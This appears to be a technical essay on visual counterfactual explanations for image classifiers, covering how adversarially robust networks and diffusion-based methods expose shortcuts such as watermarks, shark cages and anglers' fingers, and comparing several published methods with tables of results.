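|---|---|
| two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| nine adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks more alike without bringing them closer to the monkeys. The test used only two animals, with 100 neurons each, and its pictures showed unaltered objects on natural backgrounds, so it doesn't contradict the finding that robust networks are better at choosing which small changes will move a neuron. But the result weakens the inference that people will agree with robust networks because those networks agree with each other. Part of the transfer that McNeal and Ratan Murty found could come from a solution that robust networks share with each other but not with the brain. The recordings by Prince and colleagues avoid this problem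 because they measured a monkey's responses.

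## Can a change be class-specific and still show the wrong thing?

People can fail to see the target class in an altered picture even when the change looks nothing like noise. A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training photographs, including things that merely tend to appear beside the object, which researchers call shortcuts or spurious features. If a robust classifier relies on one, the search for a counterfactual can add it to the picture in a recognisable form. The change is then specific to the class as the classifier has learned it, but it doesn't depict that class.

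### Apples, sharks and fish

Boreiko and colleagues came across three such cases on ImageNet while making l1.5 counterfactuals for their multiple-norm ResNet-50.

The first involved "granny smith", a green apple. Photographs altered towards this class kept gaining text-like shapes. One was of a bell pepper, which the network then classified as a granny smith with a confidence of 0.94. Apples carry no text, so the researchers suspected watermarks and checked the training photographs by hand. Of the 1,300 granny smith photographs, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from iStockphoto.

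Grid-like structures appeared when the target was "white shark" but not when it was "tiger shark" or "hammerhead". Starting from a photograph of a coral reef, the search for a tiger shark produced a shark coming in from the left, while the search for a white shark produced only a grid. Many white shark training photographs show parts of the cage that protects the photographer.

Anglers like to be photographed holding tench, a freshwater fish, and counterfactuals for "tench" sometimes contained human fingers or faces. Researchers already knew of this shortcut, so finding it in the counterfactuals is a useful check that they can reveal shortcuts.

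These pictures are evidence that a cage is enough to raise the white shark score, but not that the network needs one. Drawing bars may use less of the limited perturbation budget than drawing a shark, and the same network may recognise a shark in open water perfectly well. The choice of generation budget also affects what one finds. The l2 counterfactuals also showed all three shortcuts, but the l1 counterfactuals had too many artefacts to be useful for finding them.

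### The watermark test

Text-like shapes in an altered picture only suggest an explanation, so Boreiko and colleagues tested it. They added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to ImageNet test pictures and ran the robust network, a plain ResNet-50, and a much larger EfficientNet-B7 on the pictures with and without it. The EfficientNet-B7 was also trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million pictures. Adding the watermark alone changed the robust network's prediction for the bell pepper from "bell pepper" (0.95) to "granny smith" (0.65).

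In the table, precision is the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that really show one, and recall is the share of granny smith pictures that get the label. The last column is calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with 30 test pictures per class.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, granny smith | Recall, granny smith | Other pictures labelled "granny smith" |
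|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 14 → 27 |
| plain ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 3 → 13 |

Some of this could be general confusion, because the watermark lowers accuracy overall. Boreiko and colleagues point out that its lines resemble features of classes such as bow, safety pin and reel. But if the extra errors were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, each class would gain about 2 wrong pictures for the robust network, 4 for the plain one and fewer than 1 for the EfficientNet. Granny Smith gained 13, 19 and 10. The watermark therefore does make the networks favour Granny Smith, but the effect is small, since the test has nearly 30,000 pictures of other things. Retraining without the 90 watermarked photographs would test more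 directly whether they cause it.

Boreiko and colleagues take the EfficientNet's result as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks. A simpler possibility is that the network learned the shortcut from its labels, since an earlier network trained on ImageNet had labelled the EfficientNet's JFT training pictures.

### Shortcuts that many networks share

The watermark harmed the plain ResNet-50 more than the robust network used to find it. A plain network's own counterfactuals look like noise, so they would never have exposed the problem.

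In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested how 20 ordinary ImageNet networks respond to watermarks. They stamped random seven-character strings in four scripts on 998 pictures and measured which class scores reacted. Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Researchers had already linked them to the class "carton", but "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" reacted too, and in some networks, such as GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes did. With Latin letters, the classes that reacted most were ones where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket". So the granny smith shortcut is probably either tied to one company's watermark, not to lettering in general, or too weak to stand out in this kind of ranking.

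Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), whose group overlaps with Boreiko's, searched more systematically in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They used the same kind of multiple-norm network and split each class score into components that capture different groups of training photographs. To see what each component responds to, they started from a plain grey picture and followed the component's gradient within an l2 budget of 30. A person then looked at the resulting picture, the training photographs that activated the component most, and heat maps, and judged whether the component showed something other than the object. This review took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 shortcuts in 233 classes remained.

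Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contain the shortcut without the object. Both the robust network and three ordinary ones classified bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". A feeder with bees on it was still classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the training set.

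### Why robustness leaves shortcuts in place

Adversarial training only removes features that a small change can create or destroy. Suppose the bars of a cage cover 1% of a 224 × 224 picture, which is about 1,500 colour values, and painting them shifts each value by 0.2. This change has an l2 length of about 7.8, well beyond the training radius of 3 but within the generation budget of 12. The training therefore doesn't push the network to ignore the bars. If anything, a large, high-contrast pattern is the sort of feature the network keeps using after adversarial training.

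The off-manifold account of readable gradients doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Some real photographs contain cage bars, so adding bars can keep a picture on or near the data manifold. If every training photograph with bars shows a white shark, even an ideal classifier for those photographs would label pictures with bars "white shark", and it would be wrong only on pictures from other sources.

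### Explaining the classifier or depicting the class

A counterfactual can illustrate a class or explain a classifier, but when the classifier relies on a shortcut, the same image may not do both well. If a counterfactual for "white shark" adds a cage, the cage is no use to someone who wants a picture of a shark, but it reveals something important about what the classifier responds to. Boreiko and colleagues state that their main aim is to explain the classifier, not necessarily to make the best-looking images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* similarly argues that a poor-looking counterfactual that correctly reveals the features in use is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't.

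Most of the measures described earlier reward changes that look like the target class. A participant in the user study who saw text spread over a pepper would have had no reason to tick "introduces meaningful features of the target class", even if the picture accurately showed what the network relies on. Stray text can also raise the FID. But the measures can reward a shortcut too. If the comparison set is the target class's training photographs, fingers around a tench bring the picture closer to them. Oracle networks trained on ImageNet may share the shortcut and accept the picture for the wrong reason. A poor score can therefore mean a bad search, a fragile classifier or an accurate picture of a biased one, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

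Some newer methods suppress shortcuts in the image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) aims to limit changes to spurious factors. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a heat map to choose the region that matters most for the original class, and freeze the rest. They reasonably worry that if a method alters details the classifier doesn't use, people will wrongly conclude that it does use them. But freezing the background would also hide any shortcut located there, as a cage usually is. I consider this a serious drawback for auditing a classifier.

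Other recent work treats exposing shortcuts as the goal. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) describes counterfactuals as a promising diagnostic tool for shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that the counterfactuals for one picture should together reveal every feature the classifier relies on, and that each should ideally change only one concept. If a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, one counterfactual might reveal only the hat. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* presents a method that makes several counterfactuals for each picture and blocks each new one from repeating the last. The paper then uses the results to repair a classifier and reduce its reliance on shortcuts.

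There is also evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut before test accuracy does. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell zebras from horses and varied the share of training images with a planted watermark. At a 25% share, the watermark ranked between second and third in importance among 12 picture segments, but its effect on accuracy was only 3.6%. At the extreme, the network had learned only the watermark. The study used heat maps, not counterfactuals, and its watermark shares were far above the 7% found in granny smith photographs.

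### Does the training threat model change the shortcuts?

It probably changes how much a network relies on them. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model. Take a classifier with one input for the object and one for a shortcut, both equal to 1 in a typical training picture:

| Weight on object | Weight on shortcut | Score, typical picture | Score if the shortcut is −1 | Score lost per unit of radius: l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
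|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Dividing the weight between the object and the shortcut makes an l1 or l2 attack less effective, because the attacker has to spread the budget over two inputs. Training against those attacks therefore favors using the shortcut. An l-infinity attack can change both inputs by the full budget, so training against it favors the shortcut only if the shortcut has a larger scale than the object. If the shortcut's typical value is 3, a weight of one third on the shortcut alone gives the same score and loses only 0.33 per unit of attack budget.

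Tests on real networks are consistent with this. Moayeri and colleagues took 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half l2 and half l-infinity, and moved objects onto backgrounds from random classes. Nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks lost more accuracy than the plain networks. The l2-trained ResNet-50 with radius 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the plain ResNet-50. Robust networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual settings, than their lower clean accuracy would predict. This did not happen on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the link between object and background intact.

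Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, add that l-infinity perturbations can even reduce reliance on a shortcut when the shortcut is only moderately correlated with the class. When the correlation is very strong, the perturbations do this only if the object is easier to learn than the shortcut. Perturbations bounded by l2 gave no consistent improvement. These results come from linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, so they are only a reason to test networks trained with l-infinity perturbations.

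Neuhaus and colleagues also measured reliance on shortcuts directly, with 75 photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. Their score is the chance that a real picture of the class gets a higher class probability than a picture with only the shortcut, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random. Their multiple-norm network scored 0.630 and an l2-trained one 0.651, against 0.851 for a plain ResNet-50. The comparison is unfair to the multiple-norm network, because its rankings helped choose the photographs. Networks with 57% accuracy also give many real pictures of the class a low probability, which by itself lowers the score. Plain networks that helped choose the photographs still scored about 0.80 to 0.83, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

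In the watermark test, by contrast, the plain ResNet-50 gained more false granny smith predictions than the robust one. The type of shortcut may explain the difference. Small changes can imitate or erase the thin lines of a translucent watermark more easily than a whole background, so adversarial training may make a model rely less on watermarks and more on backgrounds, though nobody has tested this.

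Training against l1 and l2 changes gave the better-looking visual counterfactuals in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ablations, but if the linear argument carries over, it also favours shortcuts. It is still unclear whether different threat models lead to different shortcuts or only to more or less of the same ones. The counterfactuals that exposed the watermarks, cages and fingers all came from one network. Boreiko and colleagues also had CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise, for common corruptions and against perceptual attacks, but did not examine those for shortcuts.

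## Does a generative model remove the need for a robust classifier?

The counterfactuals that exposed watermarks, cages and fingers were made by changing pixels directly. That method needs a robust classifier, which is less accurate on ordinary photographs than the network most people use and want explained. Many researchers now use a generative model to keep the images realistic, so the classifier only has to guide the changes. Zeng and colleagues describe diffusion models as a major direction because they capture so well what photographs look like.

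### Steering a diffusion model

The 2022 method of Augustin and colleagues, called DVCE for "diffusion visual counterfactual explanations", starts from a photograph and adds noise up to the halfway point of a 200-step diffusion process. Each of the remaining steps then works as follows:

1. The diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner picture.
2. It also estimates the finished, noise-free picture, and the classifier computes its gradient on this estimate, because ordinary classifiers can't cope with heavy noise.
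3. The method shifts the proposal in a direction that raises the target class's probability and keeps the estimate close to the original photograph in l1 distance.

In symbols, the estimate and the shift are

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad g=0.1\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}-0.15\,\frac{b}{\|b\|}$$

Here xₜ is the noisy picture, ε is the model's estimate of the noise in it, and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The vector a is the gradient of the target's log-probability, and b is the gradient of the l1 distance. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two weights work for every picture and classifier. It also discards the length of the classifier's gradient, so a weak and meaningless gradient has as much influence as a strong one.

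A picture noised halfway through a standard linear schedule keeps about 28% of its original contrast. The layout survives, but the diffusion model has to fill in most of the fine detail with whatever is typical of photographs. Suppose a classifier recognises cheetahs only by their dark spots. A pixel search would add spots. Once spots start to appear on a cat-like animal, a diffusion model may also add the dark lines that run down a cheetah's face, although the classifier has never used them. The lines make the image look more like a cheetah, but they also make it harder to tell which features the classifier uses.

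Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the l1.5 search and with Blended Diffusion, an older editing method that they adapted to the task. All three explained the same robust ResNet-50, and 20 people rated the pictures:

| Method | Average FID | Rated meaningful | Rated realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% |
| l1.5 search | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% |

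Since the classifier is the same in every row, the gain over the l1.5 search comes from the diffusion model. The diffusion model also makes larger changes, with an average l2 length of 48 compared with 26 for the l1.5 search. Blended Diffusion was rated highest for realism and lowest for meaning. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call a picture realistic whether or not it showed the target class.

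### The cone around the explained classifier's gradient

The diffusion model alone doesn't rescue an ordinary classifier. When Augustin and colleagues steered with the conventionally trained Swin, the pictures hardly changed, yet in one example Swin's confidence in the target reached 0.99. They therefore brought in the robust ResNet-50 as a helper. Let v be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain and w the gradient of the robust one, both scaled to length 1. All directions within 30° of v form a cone. If w lies inside the cone, the method follows w. Otherwise it moves w to the nearest direction on the cone's surface,

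$$u=\cos 30^\circ\, v+\sin 30^\circ\, w_\perp$$

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, scaled to length 1. The explained classifier's probability still rises along u, at 87% of the steepest possible rate. This is the method's guarantee that it explains the right classifier.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because gradients in a space of 196,608 colour values are rarely close to one another. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) measured the angle between v and w while making counterfactuals from 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in about 97.7% of cases. The method therefore almost always uses the formula for u. If the two gradients are at right angles, u is 0.87v + 0.5w, so three quarters of its squared length comes from the explained classifier and a quarter from the robust one. But an ordinary classifier's share is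 mostly fine grain, which the denoising probably removes, while the robust classifier's share adds features of the target class.

Farid and colleagues also guided the generation with the robust classifier alone, without the classifier being explained, and in their examples the images were much the same. This undermines part of Augustin and colleagues' interpretation of their results. They compared three accurate classifiers and found that, for stupas and churches, the changes for each were mainly to the roofs and towers. The same robust classifier was used with all three, so it may be the reason the changes were similar.

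### What remains without the cone

Väth and colleagues evaluated DVCE by removing one component at a time. The table gives each network's target accuracy and the range of oracle target accuracy over the other trained networks, which stand in for human judges. The UNet is a classifier trained on noisy images to guide diffusion models, and SimCLR learned its features without labels.

| Explained network | Target accuracy, full method | without the cone | without the denoised estimate | Oracles, full method | Oracles, without the cone |
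|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| UNet, noise-trained | 99% | 95% | 99% | 36–57% | 5–30% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 91% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 37% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 35% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 57% | 0% | 7–20% | 1–3% |
| random weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

Without the cone, most networks still classified their pictures as the target class, but the oracles mostly did not, as happens with adversarial examples. The random network is the clearest case of content that comes from the robust helper. The cone makes no difference for the robust ResNet-50 because that network is its own helper.

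The classifier being explained also seems to help guide the generation, at least for ConvNeXt. With the robust ResNet-50 as the oracle, the share accepted was 1% for ConvNeXt without the cone and 21% for the random network, while the full method reached 28%. The full method also exceeded the sum of these two shares with the other three oracles, by 7 to 20 points. Adding the shares is only a rough test, and the largest surplus was with Swin as the oracle, which probably shares ConvNeXt's weaknesses.

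Removing the denoised estimate lowered target accuracy by 58 points for ConvNeXt, 55 for Swin and 45 for SimCLR, but did not lower it for the UNet or the robust network. Väth and colleagues attribute this to both having trained on noisy images, but only the UNet did. The robust network trained on attacked images, so adversarial training seems to have made its gradient usable under heavy noise as well. AlexNet, which had neither kind of training, lost only 8 points, and Väth and colleagues guess that its small capacity protects it.

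The table also allows a comparison of noise training with adversarial training, because all the networks use the same generator. With AlexNet as the oracle and no cone, the target appeared in 21% of the pictures made with the noise-trained UNet, 6% with ConvNeXt, 11% with Swin and 72% with the robust network. Noise training helped here, but far less than adversarial training. The networks also differ in size and design, and the scores vary widely between the six starting classes.

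### Generators that already know the target class

DVCE uses a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that every feature of the target class must come from a classifier. Some later methods drop the auxiliary robust classifier and use a generator trained with class labels.

Farid and colleagues use diffusion models that accept a class label or a text prompt. Such a model can estimate the noise in an image with and without the target class, and the difference between the two estimates behaves like the gradient of an implicit classifier. At each position in the compressed image, their method compares this difference with the gradient of the classifier being explained. It keeps the explained classifier's gradient where the angle between the two is at most 45° (50° for the text version) and sets it to zero elsewhere.

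On an ordinary ResNet-50 and 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the filter improved the FID of the label version from 21.7 to 14.0 but reduced the share of pictures that reached the target class from 98.4% to 83.1%. The pictures that no longer reached it had presumably done so only through adversarial noise.

This method uses only the explained classifier's own gradient, with no helper mixed in, but its selection step can also supply the class. In the text version each position has four values, and a random direction in four dimensions falls within 50° of a given one about 12% of the time. A network with random weights would therefore keep its gradient at about one position in eight, and each gradient it kept would point roughly in the generator's estimated direction of the target. The method then rescales what is left to full strength. An untrained classifier could thus still steer towards the target,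 so the random-weights test of Väth and colleagues matters as much here.

Farid and colleagues offer a check that doesn't depend on how the pictures look. They took photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified and made counterfactuals towards the correct class. In one, a young bald eagle gained an adult's white head, which suggested that the network relies on this feature. They collected 50 photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and the network got 88% of them wrong. Training its last layer on half of these cut the error on the other half by 40 percentage points. The test ties the counterfactual to the network's behaviour, although an ornithologist might have guessed the cause from the mistakes alone.

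The 2025 method of Luu and colleagues relies even more on the generator. It denoises only the region that its heat map selects and sets the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. This pruned gradient points less than 90° away from the full one, so a small step along it still raises the target's probability. Pruning slows progress, which Luu and colleagues see as an advantage because the region has to change more before the classifier's prediction does.

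The new method's counterfactuals for a ResNet-50 reached the target class 98.5% to 100% of the time. Their FIDs were 44 to 63 on three pairs of animal classes, against 122 to 163 for DVCE. The comparison is uneven because DVCE explained a different network, Swin, and because the new method leaves the background alone, which keeps the image statistics close to those of the originals. More importantly, a text prompt naming the target class guides the denoising, so when a cougar cub acquires spots, they may come from the prompt rather than from the classifier.

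Zeng and colleagues raise this objection to latent-diffusion and text-guided methods in general, and *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that counterfactuals from generative models may not match how a classifier actually makes its decisions. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids the problem by building the classifier into the generator, as a layer of concepts that a user can switch on and off. The method therefore explains only its own classifier and can't help someone inspect a network they already have.

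### Taking the distance from a robust network

A robust network can also shape a counterfactual without contributing a class gradient. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (January 2026) explains ordinary VGG-19 classifiers and uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only to measure distance. An image generator produces a chain of pictures that leads from the original to a real example of the target class, say from a cat to some dog. The method then minimises the chain's energy,

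$$E=\frac12\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(x_{i+1})-h_k(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where hₖ is the activation of the robust network's layer k, wₖ is a weight that offsets differences in layer size, and δt is the spacing of the pictures along the chain. Squaring penalises jumps. Ten steps of length 1 add up to 10, and a single step of length 10 contributes 100.

In a second phase, the far end of the chain can also move. The method adds the classifier's loss there and periodically cuts the chain back to the nearest picture that the classifier already labels as the target. This gradually pulls the dog towards the cat for as long as the classifier still labels it a dog.

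The paper credits the robust distance for this method's lead over its rivals in the earlier comparison, but the distance can't be the whole reason. Noise that fools VGG-19 barely changes a robust network's activations, so it would add almost nothing to the energy. The starting point probably matters too, because this chain begins at a real dog, while the rival methods begin at the cat and can stop at the first adversarial example. The classifier then mostly determines how dog-like the image must be. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show which features of the dog the classifier relies on.

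### CounterFlow and a robust classifier

CounterFlow, which Sevellec and colleagues published in October 2026, makes it possible to measure how much the generative model and the classifier each contribute. It trains a network to transform pictures from any CIFAR-10 class into any other, using pairs of similar pictures from the two classes. A second loss, with weight λ, rewards outputs that the classifier being explained assigns to the target class. After training, generating a counterfactual takes 40 small steps along the learned path and no longer uses the classifier's gradient.

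| Training of CounterFlow | Pictures that reach the target | FID against the target class |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary classifier, λ = 0 | 68.9% | 67.6 |
| ordinary classifier, λ = 0.1 (default) | 100% | 62.5 |
| ordinary classifier, λ = 0.5 | 100% | 74.0 |
| robust classifier, λ = 0.1 | 83.5% | 55.7 |

When λ = 0, the classifier's gradient has no effect, yet more than two thirds of the images still reach the target. The classifier's prediction also tends to change early in the process. The remaining steps only make the new object more plausible, so much of the visible change is unnecessary for changing the prediction.

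The robust classifier, a PreActResNet-18, gave the lowest FID. Sevellec and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes the small directions that the second loss could otherwise exploit. Fewer images cross the boundary, and those that do must show a real change. The 16.5% that failed can only have worsened the FID, so the true gain may be larger than 6.8 points.

The robust classifier may help only because its loss has a weaker effect on the images. In the λ rows, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 worsened the FID by 11.5 points, so the ordinary classifier's loss makes images less realistic when weighted too heavily. Training with an ordinary classifier and a λ between 0 and 0.1 would show whether a weaker effect gives the same gain. Sevellec and colleagues tested only one robust network and don't state which norm it was trained against.

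### How much the training threat model still decides

The need for a robust classifier depends on what class information the generator has. If it has none, and no other robust network is involved, the classifier must supply the target class, and the result depends almost entirely on how the classifier was trained. With AlexNet as the oracle, the robust ResNet-50 reaches 72% and ConvNeXt 6%, a gap as clear as any in the pixel-space comparisons. If the generator is given the target class, the classifier's training mostly affects how often the image reaches that class and how much it must change to get there. DVCE and the geodesic method succeed with ordinary classifiers, but each also uses a robust network elsewhere.

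None of these studies compared training threat models with the generator held fixed. Augustin and colleagues found that DVCE worked similarly well with three robust networks of different designs, but they had fine-tuned all three against multiple norms. The ranking of l2, l1, l-infinity and perceptual training from the pixel-space ablations may therefore not hold with a diffusion model. The differences would probably be smaller, since denoising should remove many of the artefacts that set l-infinity and perceptual training apart. Denoising is less likely to remove shortcuts such as cage bars and watermarks, because they occur in real photographs. A generator trained on those photographs will draw them convincingly if the classifier steers it that way, and may add a few even without that steering.
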